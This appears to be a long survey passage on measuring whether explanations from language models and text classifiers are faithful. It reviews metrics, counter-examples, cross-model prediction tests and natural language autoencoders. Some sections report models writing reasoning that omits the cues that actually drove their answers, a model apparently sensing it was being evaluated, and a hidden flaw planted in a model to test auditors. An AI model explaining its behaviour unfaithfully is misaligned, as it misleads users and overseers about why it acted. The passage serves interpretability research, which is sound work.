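A language model can also explain an answer in its own words. It may write the explanation after the answer (a post-hoc explanation) or write out its reasoning before answering (a chain of thought). Neither kind of explanation gives each input word a score, so measures that compare such scores, like the Jensen-Shannon divergence, don't apply.

A counter-example needs two written explanations that give different reasons, and wording is a poor guide to whether they do. "She has only just joined the company" and "Her tenure is very short" give the same reason, while "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer" differ by one word but give different reasons. Language models also usually generate text with some randomness, so one model can word the same explanation differently each time.

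### Two models with the same answer and different reasons

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) describes two language models that explained the same answer differently. When asked whether an employee was likely to leave her company soon, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 both answered yes. The employee was between 31 and 40, had a bachelor's degree and a badly paid entry-level job, and had been at the company for less than three years. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time there, while Sonnet 4.5 cited her low salary and junior position for someone of her age and education.

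GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 probably gave the same first answer for different reasons, so both explanations may be right. When the question gave her a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company, GPT-5.2 changed its answer to no and Sonnet 4.5 still answered yes, as their explanations suggested. At least one explanation would have to be wrong only if models that make the same decision always reason the same way.

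To turn such a pair into a test, a researcher needs to know in advance why each model gives its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, arranged this by editing what models take to be true:

1. They start with a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?"
2. They make two versions of a model. One has the added information that Rihanna is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no.
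3. They write an explanation to match each version: "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer".
4. They ask a faithfulness metric to score both explanations for the first version. The metric should give the researcher explanation the higher score.

In the main experiments, the added information was a sentence in the prompt, so the two versions had the same weights and differed only in their input. The design deliberately makes both versions give the same answer for different reasons, so an explanation that is right for one version is wrong for the other. It therefore doesn't rely on the model assumption.

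### How often the metrics preferred the faithful explanation

Zaman and Srivastava tested six metrics:

- Filler Tokens replaces the explanation with dots and measures how far the model's confidence in its answer falls.
- Early Answering does the same after cutting the explanation to its first third.
- Adding Mistakes does the same after inserting an error.
- Paraphrasing rewords the explanation, and gives a higher score the less the confidence falls.
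- CC-SHAP computes SHAP values for the words of the question, once for the answer and once for the explanation, and measures how well the two sets agree.
- Simulatability measures whether the explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer.

The table gives the share of pairs in which each metric scored the faithful explanation higher, with ties counted as half. Random scoring would give 0.5. Each cell lists the result for Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) first, then Gemma 2 (9 billion).

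| Metric | Fact checking | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Early Answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP (chain of thought) | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |
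| CC-SHAP (post-hoc) | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.438 / 0.658 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 |

Only Filler Tokens beat chance in every column with both models. The multi-step questions were the hardest, probably because the two explanations share most of their text. In one example, the explanations differ only in whether Baldwin has three or four children, and the conclusion in both is that he doesn't have more than Eastwood, who has seven.

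Simulatability scored about 0.5 because it almost always produced a tie. In the first version of the paper, Zaman and Srivastava counted ties as failures, and simulatability scored the faithful explanation higher in only about 1% of pairs on most tasks. The Rihanna example suggests a reason for the ties, since both explanations state that she is not a singer and so reveal the answer equally well.

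Filler Tokens may also succeed simply because one of the two explanations contradicts the prompt. Its score is the model's confidence with the explanation minus its confidence with the dots. The dots are nearly the same for both explanations, so the comparison mostly depends on which explanation makes the model more confident. The prompt has just described Rihanna as a researcher, and only one explanation agrees with that. The metric might do much worse on an unfaithful explanation that fits everything in the prompt.

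The results also depend on small choices in how the metric is defined. The first version of the paper measured how much confidence changed but ignored the direction. Under that definition, Filler Tokens scored 0.280 on fact checking with Gemma, far below chance. The published version counts only a fall in confidence as a sign of faithfulness, which raised the score to 0.893. A yes-or-no version of the metric, which checks only whether the answer changes, scored 0.500 on fact checking with Qwen, while the graded version scored 0.828.

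### Whether the edited models use the added facts

The design works only if the model answers because of the added fact. In the Rihanna example it almost certainly does, since Rihanna really is a singer and the model would otherwise be unlikely to say no. This is less clear in the counting task. Two of "apple, dog, grape" are fruits, and the count is still two if the prompt states that apples are animals and dogs are fruits, so a model that ignored the added facts would also answer correctly.

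Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by comparing the probabilities that each version of the model assigned to the two explanations. On fact checking, the matching explanation was more probable in nearly all pairs. On a fourth task, on analogies about capital cities, it was more probable in fewer than half. They call those results unreliable, and the table omits them. Editing Qwen's weights instead of the prompt gave similar scores except on fact checking, where the weight edits often failed.

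Zaman and Srivastava also supplied the explanations themselves. When Qwen generated its own explanations for the counting and analogy tasks, they often did not reflect the edits. The experiment can therefore show that a metric fails to detect a false reason, but it does not measure how often models give false reasons. It also cannot evaluate a metric that changes the question and asks the model for a new explanation, because the supplied explanations were prepared for the original question.

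### Changing a feature that the explanation leaves out

Altering the question makes it possible to test explanations that a model really wrote. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach for chains of thought in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put cues in the prompt that biased models' answers, and found that the written reasoning did not mention the cues. The argument runs as follows:

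1. Changing a certain feature of the question changes the model's answer.
2. The model's explanation of its original answer does not mention that feature.
3. A faithful explanation mentions the features that decided the answer.
4. Therefore the explanation is not faithful.

The argument needs only one model, and it doesn't assume that the same answers come from the same reasoning. Its third premise can be disputed, because no explanation can list everything that might have changed the answer. If a model is close to undecided, almost any feature could change its answer. The argument is strongest when the explanation also implies that the answer would stay the same.

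When a cue doesn't change the model's answer, the test also gives no evidence about whether the model's explanation would have mentioned the cue if it had. Mayne and colleagues point out that newer models increasingly resist biasing cues, so tests built on them find fewer failures regardless of how faithful the explanations are. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that changing people's demographic details had much less effect on proprietary models, probably because of how their developers trained them.

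### How well explanations predict answers to altered questions

Mayne and colleagues therefore asked whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do, which can reveal successes as well as failures. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families in seven tasks. Six tasks used descriptions of real or realistic people:

- whether a patient has heart disease
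- whether a patient has diabetes
- whether a patient's breast cancer came back
- whether an employee will leave
- whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year
- whether a bank customer subscribed to a savings product

The seventh asked which group of people a self-driving car should hit when its brakes fail.

Each task used 1,000 pairs of similar questions. In the six tasks about people, the second question came from the same dataset as the first and differed from it in at most two features. This avoids the impossible cases that automatic editing can create, such as a patient in her thirties who reached menopause after 40.

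Five language models, four of which were also among the 18 tested, then acted as predictors. They saw the first question, the tested model's answer and the second question, and predicted its answer to the second question both with and without its explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

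For Sonnet 4.5, accuracy rose 9.3 points, from 72.5% to 81.8%, which is about 34% of the largest possible rise (27.5 points).

Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11% to 37%. Mayne and colleagues also counted an explanation as highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. These are the results for some of the models:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | Highly misleading |
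|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models gave the worst explanations of their own behaviour, but above a modest size, explanation quality showed no clear trend. Making models reason for longer before answering helped little or not at all. In the Qwen models, the short explanations written for users predicted behaviour better than the chains of thought, which were about five times as long.

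The gain varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the self-driving car dilemmas, where the explanations of all four Gemma models made the predictions worse. In one dilemma, a car could hit a barrier and kill its four male passengers, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose the barrier, explaining that a car should not actively swerve into people. When the men and women changed places, both models chose to swerve, which again killed the four men.

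### The income example

In the income task, Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman aged 25 to 54 who had never married earned more than $50,000. She had a vocational degree and worked full-time as an executive manager in the private sector. In its explanation, the model called her occupation "the dominant factor" and also discussed her degree and the gender pay gap, but not her race or marital status. When the question described a Black, divorced woman with the same job, hours and education, the model predicted that she earned less.

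The explanation left out whatever changed the answer, and anyone who relied on it would have mispredicted the second answer. But race and marital status changed together, so the example does not show which mattered. The explanation also listed several reasons for doubt, so the model may have been close to undecided.

Chance could also explain failed predictions, because each model answered each question only once. Mayne and colleagues measured this effect by repeating the questions many times with Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B. A predictor that always predicted the model's most frequent answer would have achieved a gain of 78% for Qwen and 91% for Gemma, compared with actual gains of 36% and 35%. Randomness therefore explains only a minority of the failed predictions in those two models, but it could still explain any single case.

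The example doesn't seem typical of how models treat race, either. Across all models, explanations in the income task were no more likely to be highly misleading when race, sex or age changed than when it stayed the same, but changing the level of education raised the rate by roughly half. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they weighed relevant features and were not hiding social bias.

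### How much of the gain is due to faithfulness

An explanation can help a predictor without describing how the tested model reached its answer. To check for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. They used the best three models in each family:

| Family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with borrowed explanation |
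|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was always more useful than a borrowed one, which suggests that it contains some information specific to that model. But the borrowed explanations still produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Some may have been accurate for both models, since models trained on similar text could weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways. They may also have helped just by explaining the task sensibly.

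Part of the gain came from the predictors less often wrongly expecting the answer to change. When the answer stayed the same, they made this error in 17 to 39% of cases without an explanation and 12 to 20% with one. The two strongest predictors also gained only about 5 percentage points in accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. The size of the gain therefore depends on the predictor, whereas faithfulness is a relation between the explanation and the model.

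The share of highly misleading explanations may include cases where nobody could have foreseen the answer, because the definition doesn't require that the predictors would have been right without the explanation. The measure also doesn't account for faithful explanations that express uncertainty. In one case, GPT-5.2's explanation was that it had picked an outcome arbitrarily because the two were equivalent. If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but it gave the predictors no basis for a prediction.

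The positive average is compatible with the counter-examples. The car dilemma is good evidence that these models don't always give their real reasons, and the gains are evidence that their explanations are often informative. Both results come from tasks in which the models had no obvious incentive to mislead, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold when a model has such an incentive.

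### Descriptions that reconstruct a hidden state

A natural language autoencoder produces text about a single hidden state inside a model instead of an answer. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in 2026. It uses two modified copies of the model:

1. The first copy, called the verbalizer, receives the hidden state in place of a word's embedding and writes a description of a few short fragments.
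2. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and turns it back into a list of numbers.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make the squared distance between these numbers and the original hidden state as small as possible.

On three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60 to 80% of the variation in the hidden states. Always returning the average hidden state would score 0%.

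*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a good reconstruction score does not show that the description is true. Suppose a description says that a hidden state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the state. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might not make the reconstruction any worse.

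For example, suppose the hidden state is (3, 1). If the true description leads to (2.9, 1) and the false one to (3.1, 1), both have a squared error of 0.01. Both therefore pass the test even though they contradict each other, much as many accounts of the same small network passed the tests of circuits.

The bad-news example is hypothetical, but an experiment by the method's developers suggests the same problem. They removed claims about the input text from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did the most harm, but removing false claims related to the text did more harm than removing unrelated false claims. A false claim can therefore improve the score if it is close to the truth. The trends were noisy, and the experiment did not cover the disputed claims about the model's reasoning. Separately, the rate of invented details did not fall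 during training.

Changing the hidden state and observing the output is a better test of what the state does. In earlier work, researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed an internal feature for Texas and activated one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A similar intervention could distinguish between the two accounts of the "sorry" state. If that state encodes a decision to soften bad news, suppressing it should make the model deliver bad news more bluntly.

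Research on natural language autoencoders includes some interventions of this kind. In one, a model was writing a rhyming couplet, and the description of its hidden state mentioned a plan to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed a hidden state from each version, and shifted the model's hidden state by the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, so the word in the description had picked out something that affects the output.

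Even a successful intervention may not test the description's main claim. According to some descriptions, a model believed it was being evaluated, and these descriptions became less common when the developers made the prompts more realistic. The same drop would have occurred if the underlying state only tracked how artificial the prompts looked, whether or not the model believed it was being tested.

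The argument doesn't show that the descriptions are usually false. In one trial, an automated auditor with access to them found a hidden flaw that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The developers advise treating the descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other methods. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that such checks are hardest for models in ordinary use, where people most want the tool. Researchers can confirm a description of a hidden goal when they planted the goal themselves, but for a model in ordinary use they have no record of hidden goals to check against.

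## Whether equal decisions show equal reasoning

Some counter-example arguments try to show that explanations are unfaithful by finding two models that make the same decisions but get different explanations. These arguments assume that models that make the same decisions also reason the same way. A small example shows how this assumption can be false.

### Two cues that always occur together

Suppose every positive review in a test set contains both the word "great" and an exclamation mark, and no negative review contains either. Classifier W labels a review positive if it contains "great" and negative otherwise, and classifier M does the same with exclamation marks. Both label every test review correctly. If each gives a probability of 0.98 to the label it chooses, the total variation distance between their outputs is 0 on every review.

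For a positive review, a faithful attribution gives all the credit to "great" for W and to the exclamation mark for M. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between these attributions is ln 2, the maximum. By the measures used for the attention mimics, this is a perfect counter-example, yet both explanations are correct. Anyone who applied the model assumption here would reject the method because its attributions are accurate. A method that gave W and M the same attribution would not be rejected, although it would be wrong about at least one of them.

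W and M disagree on reviews with only one cue. W labels "A great cast wasted on a dull script." positive and "Avoid!" negative, while M assigns the opposite labels.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) created a similar situation for two versions of GPT-3. Each prompt contained 16 labelled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well, such as a review's sentiment and whether it ended with an exclamation mark. The models then labelled 1,200 texts in which the two features disagreed. On reviews, both versions generally followed sentiment. On question answering and natural language inference, the two versions tended to follow different rules after seeing the same examples. The original tended to use surface features, such as whether the two texts shared words, while the version further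 trained on human feedback used the meaning.

Ordinary training can also produce such differences. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on the same inference data. The copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard development set, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that failed used a strategy much like ignoring word order, while the more successful ones used syntax.

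Similar accuracy does not guarantee equal decisions, since two classifiers that are each right 84% of the time could disagree on up to 32% of the examples. The 100 copies are therefore not an exact parallel to W and M. But they show that networks with similar scores on a standard test set can work very differently, even when nobody has trained them to differ.

Researchers still use the disputed premise. One test of faithfulness listed in the 2025 survey *Towards Transparent AI* is whether attributions stay stable across models that make similar decisions. A correct method would fail that test on W and M.

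### What different explanations prove under each kind of agreement

Two models agree in the weakest sense when they give the same labels to a sample of texts, even if one is 99% confident and the other 51%. Two classifiers that choose between two labels at random agree on a single text half the time. Agreeing by chance on hundreds of texts is practically impossible, but W and M do not agree by chance. If two models agree only in this weak sense, different explanations for them prove nothing against the method.

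Equal probabilities on a sample rule out differences in confidence there, but W and M also assign equal probabilities. A larger sample helps only if it includes texts where the cues support different predictions.

A difference in explanations can prove more if the two models give equal outputs on all possible inputs, because any claim about the effect of changing the input is then true of both models or of neither. If deleting "great" lowers one model's output by 0.3, it lowers the other's by 0.3 too. So if two attributions make conflicting claims about such an effect, at least one of them is wrong.

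Explanations of a model's internal steps can still differ, because different steps can lead to the same output. Networks that learn clock arithmetic, in which 8 + 6 = 2, are an example. Each hour on a clock face is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Adding the angles gives 420°, which is 60° past a full turn, the position of 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this method the Clock algorithm and shows that some networks instead use the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points on the clock face. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 210°, and doubling that angle also gives 420°, so the midpoint determines the answer too.

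The Pizza algorithm fails on opposite points, such as 8 and 2, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Networks often run several imperfect copies of the algorithm in parallel, which presumably helps with such pairs. Even if a Clock network and a Pizza network gave the same answer to every sum, faithful accounts of their internal steps would have to differ.

A difference in explanations is direct evidence against the explanation method only when the two models carry out the same internal computation. The argument then doesn't need the disputed premise that equal decisions show equal reasoning, because equal reasoning is already assumed. The difference must come from something other than the models' reasoning, such as LIME's random sampling. Even then, the explanations have to conflict. If both models use "superb" and "moving", an explanation that mentions only "superb"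 and another that mentions only "moving" are both incomplete but not false.

Whether two computations are the same depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. An explanation at that level should be the same for both kinds of network, while an explanation of individual neurons should differ. Anyone who offers two networks as a counter-example therefore has to specify the level at which they are supposed to reason alike.

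### Why different decisions are safer evidence

The other form of counter-example, in which the explanations agree but the decisions differ, does not depend on the disputed premise. It relies on the safer premise that equal reasoning leads to equal decisions, which is nearly true by definition if "reasoning" covers everything a model does between receiving a text and giving a label.

But the same attribution can be correct for models that decide differently, as with the two classifiers that treated "great" in opposite ways. This can also happen when models differ only in their thresholds. Suppose two classifiers both add 2 points for "great" and nothing for any other word, but one outputs "positive" above 1 point and the other only above 3. They classify "a great film" differently, yet an attribution of 2 points to "great" is correct for both. A list of word scores leaves out the threshold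 because the threshold doesn't belong to any word.

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, built a test on the safer premise that different decisions show different reasoning. They made small changes to a text, such as swapping synonyms, misspelling words or changing names, until the same model gave it a different label. They expect a faithful explanation method to then rank the words differently. Their distance between the two rankings is 0 if they are the same, about 0.5 if they are unrelated and 1 if one reverses the other.

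For BERT on film-review sentences, LIME averaged between 0.74 and 0.86 depending on the kind of change, and SHAP between 0.70 and 0.84. Plain gradients scored only 0.04 to 0.18. The order was different in tests that delete words, where plain gradients ranked above gradients multiplied by the input, a method that did well on the new test.

Manna and Sett present a large distance as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A method that ranked words at random would score about 0.5, well above plain gradients. It is also doubtful that a large distance is necessary, because a linear classifier's gradient is correct but stays the same when the label flips. The same objection applies to the consistency measure. The high distances may partly reflect a change of sign. If a method scores words for the predicted label, a word that counted for "positive" counts against "negative", which reverses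 the ranking even if the word's role has not changed.

### Similar texts with different attributions

Other researchers change the text and keep the label. Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, wrote a program called ExplainFooler to look for such pairs. It works in four steps:

1. It ranks the words of a text by how much deleting each one changes the prediction.
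2. Starting with the most important, it tries up to 50 near-synonyms for each word. It leaves very common words alone and requires the same part of speech and a similar overall meaning.
3. It discards versions that get a different label.
4. From the rest, it picks the version whose attribution differs most from the original.

They attacked integrated gradients and LIME on three transformers. This table shows the average rank correlation between the old and new integrated gradients on film-review sentences, with negative correlations counted as 0. "Random" means a randomly chosen version that kept the label.

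| Words changed | DistilBERT, attack | DistilBERT, random | RoBERTa, attack | RoBERTa, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 20–30% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The attack lowered the correlation, but random rewording alone produced much of the same drop. The results also depend on the measure. When up to 10% of the words changed, the top halves of the two DistilBERT rankings shared 77% of their words after the attack and 81% after random rewording.

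A model can keep the same label while becoming much less confident in it. DistilBERT called "a sometimes tedious film" negative with 98% confidence, but after three replacements, the text was "a occasionally exasperating flick" and the confidence was 57%. Since the model was then almost undecided, a different attribution may be accurate. RoBERTa's results are stronger evidence against the attribution methods, because its average confidence stayed at 98% even after four replacements. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) describes another attack that changes explanations considerably without changing the predicted class.

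Ju and colleagues reply that the model's reasoning may have changed. A network reduces a complicated calculation to one of a few labels, so different calculations often produce the same label. Small changes to a text can flip a label, and they could also change the calculation without changing the label.

To test this without relying on an attribution method, Ju and colleagues built a two-part model. An extractor reads the sentence and selects some of its words, and a classifier receives only those words. Since the extractor passes on words and not its hidden states, the experimenters could see what information reached the classifier. On SST-2, the extractor selected about 20% of the words and the model was 85.6% accurate.

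They then searched for reworded sentences that kept the label but led the extractor to choose different words. They counted a synonym as the same word. By changing 10% of the words in a sentence, they found a version with no overlap between the old and new selections for 31.8% of sentences. Changing 20% raised this to 50.5%. In these cases the classifier reached the same label from entirely different words, so a faithful account of the words it used has to change too.

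The experiment shows that the prediction assumption can fail often, but not that it failed in the networks Sinha and colleagues attacked. A model that must discard four-fifths of a sentence may switch from one informative word to another after a tiny change, while an ordinary transformer can use both. The extractor also reads the whole sentence before selecting words, so other words may have influenced the label too.

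Ju and colleagues suggest testing attribution methods on models that resist small changes to the text and excluding low-confidence predictions. Sinha and colleagues had already included a BERT trained to resist attacks on its labels. When the attack changed up to 10% of the words, that model's correlation for integrated gradients was 0.53, lower than for the other two transformers. However, training a model to keep the same labels does not ensure that its reasoning stays the same.

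Translations raise the same problem. A test by Zaman and Belinkov compares a model's explanations of the same sentence in different languages. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) object in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that a model may rely on different cues in each language, in which case faithful explanations should differ.

### Whether the disproofs are unproductive

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that explanations lose information, so by the pigeonhole principle, explanation and reasoning must differ on some inputs. They therefore expect every method to fail somewhere, and call the trend of disproving methods by counter-example unproductive.

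The pigeonhole principle states that if there are more items than boxes, at least two items share a box. A method that highlights two words in a ten-word review has only 45 possible explanations, but models can process the review in unlimited ways, so some models that reason differently must get the same explanation. Such explanations are incomplete, but they are not necessarily wrong. For example, 2 points for "great" was correct for both classifiers, even though their thresholds differed. The limited number of explanations also does not force a method to give different explanations to models that reason alike.

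Their argument therefore works against anyone who expects an explanation to capture all of a model's reasoning, but it is weaker against counter-examples to narrower claims. When Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT to classify film reviews while giving the review text almost no attention, the resulting heatmaps were wrong about which words mattered, not just incomplete. Some counter-examples have led to remedies, such as tying each hidden state to its own word. Still, someone choosing an explanation method also needs to know how often it fails.

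Jacovi and Goldberg propose grading faithfulness instead, in two ways. One is by model and task, since a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. The other is by input, so that people could rely on the explanation of a particular decision even if the method fails elsewhere. They leave defining and measuring these grades to other researchers.

### Grading by model and task

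Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, graded attribution methods with Recursive ROAR (remove and retrain). They masked the 10% of words that a method ranked highest, retrained the model on the masked texts, computed new attributions and masked the next 10%, repeating this until every word was masked. If the method finds important words, performance should fall faster than when random words are masked. A score of 0% means the method does no better than random masking, and 100% means performance immediately drops to its level when every word is masked.

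Recomputing the attributions matters when a text contains redundant evidence. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", masking "great" leaves "liked", so a single round of attributions could look useless even if it was right. These are some of the scores:

| Dataset | Attention, LSTM | Integrated gradients, LSTM | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 66.5% | 11.4% | 26.1% |
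| IMDB | 29.8% | 32.5% | 35.1% |
| SST | 15.7% | 37.8% | 32.9% |
| Natural language inference | 36.5% | −13.9% | 56.7% |
| Artificial stories (bAbI-3) | 77.7% | 25.9% | −27.9% |

No method was best throughout, which supports grading by model and task. Attention scored higher than integrated gradients on the diabetes summaries but lower on SST. On natural language inference, integrated gradients did worse than random with the LSTM but well with RoBERTa. Some of the scores are imprecise. For example, the confidence interval for the −27.9% runs from about −77% to −10%.

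Because the procedure retrains the model, it evaluates a type of network on a task rather than one particular network, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. In the two-cue example, a network retrained without "great" would learn to use the exclamation mark, whichever cue the original network, M, used, so accuracy would fall only after both cues were removed. The false claim that M relies on "great" would therefore score as well as the true claim that it relies on the exclamation mark.

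### Grading a single model

Madsen and colleagues (2023) avoided retraining by fine-tuning the model to handle masked texts from the start. They left half the fine-tuning texts intact and masked a random share of the words in the rest, anywhere from none to all. An experimenter can then mask the highest-ranked words and measure the effect on that same model, even for a single text. They tested nine attribution methods on 16 datasets and found that methods that work by masking words were generally more faithful than those based on gradients.

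Training a model with random masking comes closest to the grading of faithfulness by input that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted, but it requires people to use a specially trained model. It may also change what the model relies on. Random masking would often hide "great" and leave the exclamation mark, or the reverse, so a classifier trained this way on the two-cue reviews would probably learn to use both cues.

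More common measures remove words from the input to an unmodified model and record how far its output falls. Ju and colleagues compared three attribution methods on a BERT sentiment classifier and showed that the way words are removed can determine which method ranks first. Leave-one-out, which deletes words, ranked first when the test also deleted them. A method that averages over likely replacements ranked first when the test replaced words. The third method, which blanks words out with padding, ranked first when the test used padding and last in the other two tests. They conclude that such a test measures how closely an attribution method resembles the test.

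Basu and Chakraborty found a similar dependence in larger models. On natural language inference, the words that received the most attention in a Llama 3.2 model preserved its decision better than random words did in 86.4% of comparisons when the experimenters deleted the other words, and in 42.6% when they replaced them. In 18 of 56 English combinations of model, dataset and attribution method, the chosen words did worse than random ones under deletion. Raw scores without the random comparison would not have shown this, because deleting almost anything damages the output.

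Measures of written explanations also disagree. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two faithfulness measures gave opposite verdicts on 48% of explanations for a set of commonsense questions, averaged over four language models. This is close to the 50% expected if each verdict were a fair coin flip.

### Comparing scores across models

Grading by model also requires scores that mean the same thing for different models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that the standard perturbation scores do not. Suppose two classifiers add up four features, all present in the input. One adds 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other adds 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both outputs are 1, and in each case these numbers are the correct attribution. Comprehensiveness here means removing the features from most to least important and averaging the total fall in output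 after each step:

- For the first classifier, the output has fallen by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, an average of 0.75.
- For the second, it has fallen by 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, an average of 0.90.

The second classifier scores higher only because it relies on fewer features, although both attributions are perfect.

The same problem occurs in trained networks. On short Yelp reviews, the highest score any ranking of the words could achieve was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and around 0.8 for one BERT model. A score of 0.25 would therefore be nearly perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that had compared such scores across models.

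Their remedy is to rescale each score by the lowest and highest scores possible for that model and text:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both four-feature classifiers then score 1. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of removal, and ten words can be removed in more than 3.6 million orders, so an approximate search was used for longer texts. This search took about ten minutes for a 512-token text with BERT, and one dataset needed a much wider search than the others.

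Rescaling the scores often changed which models appeared to have more faithful explanations, but mostly preserved the order of the attribution methods within a model. Models still differed after rescaling: on longer Yelp reviews, the best method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same film reviews. This supports grading faithfulness separately for each model, but a normalised score still depends on how the experimenter removes words.

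### What a faithful explanation leaves unsettled

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, consider scientists who explain an accurate model to learn about the world. Accuracy is how well the model's outputs match what happens, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Neither shows whether the model reaches its outputs in the way the world produces the outcomes, even if faithfulness could be measured perfectly.

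One of their examples is a study by DeGrave and colleagues of networks that detected a respiratory infection in chest X-rays. The explanations highlighted the markers at the edge of the image that label left and right. Swapping these markers between images changed the output far more than swapping random patches did, so the networks used them and the explanations were faithful. But the markers have nothing to do with the disease, and predicted it only because the images of infected and healthy patients came from different sources. The networks' performance fell by about half at new hospitals.

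Oh and Jin then imagine a cue that matches the disease in all available data, such as the way patients lie for the X-ray. A model that uses the patient's position and a model that detects the disease itself would make the same predictions for every patient on record, just as W and M agree on every test review. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Researchers would need an image of a sick patient lying as a healthy one does, which they could get by altering an existing image or finding a ward where everyone lies the same way. Either step requires knowledge of the disease that neither the model nor its explanation supplies.

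In their last case, a model matches the world on every input but works differently inside, so a faithful explanation of the model would still describe the world incorrectly. One reply is to build known causes into the model so that it can succeed only by using them. Oh and Jin accept that the model's explanation could then describe the world correctly, but point out that the knowledge came from the model's designers.

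Their argument concerns scientific discovery, where a faithful explanation can still suggest hypotheses to test. A rejected loan applicant instead wants to know why the model refused the loan, and a faithful explanation gives the model's reason even if it is a bad one.
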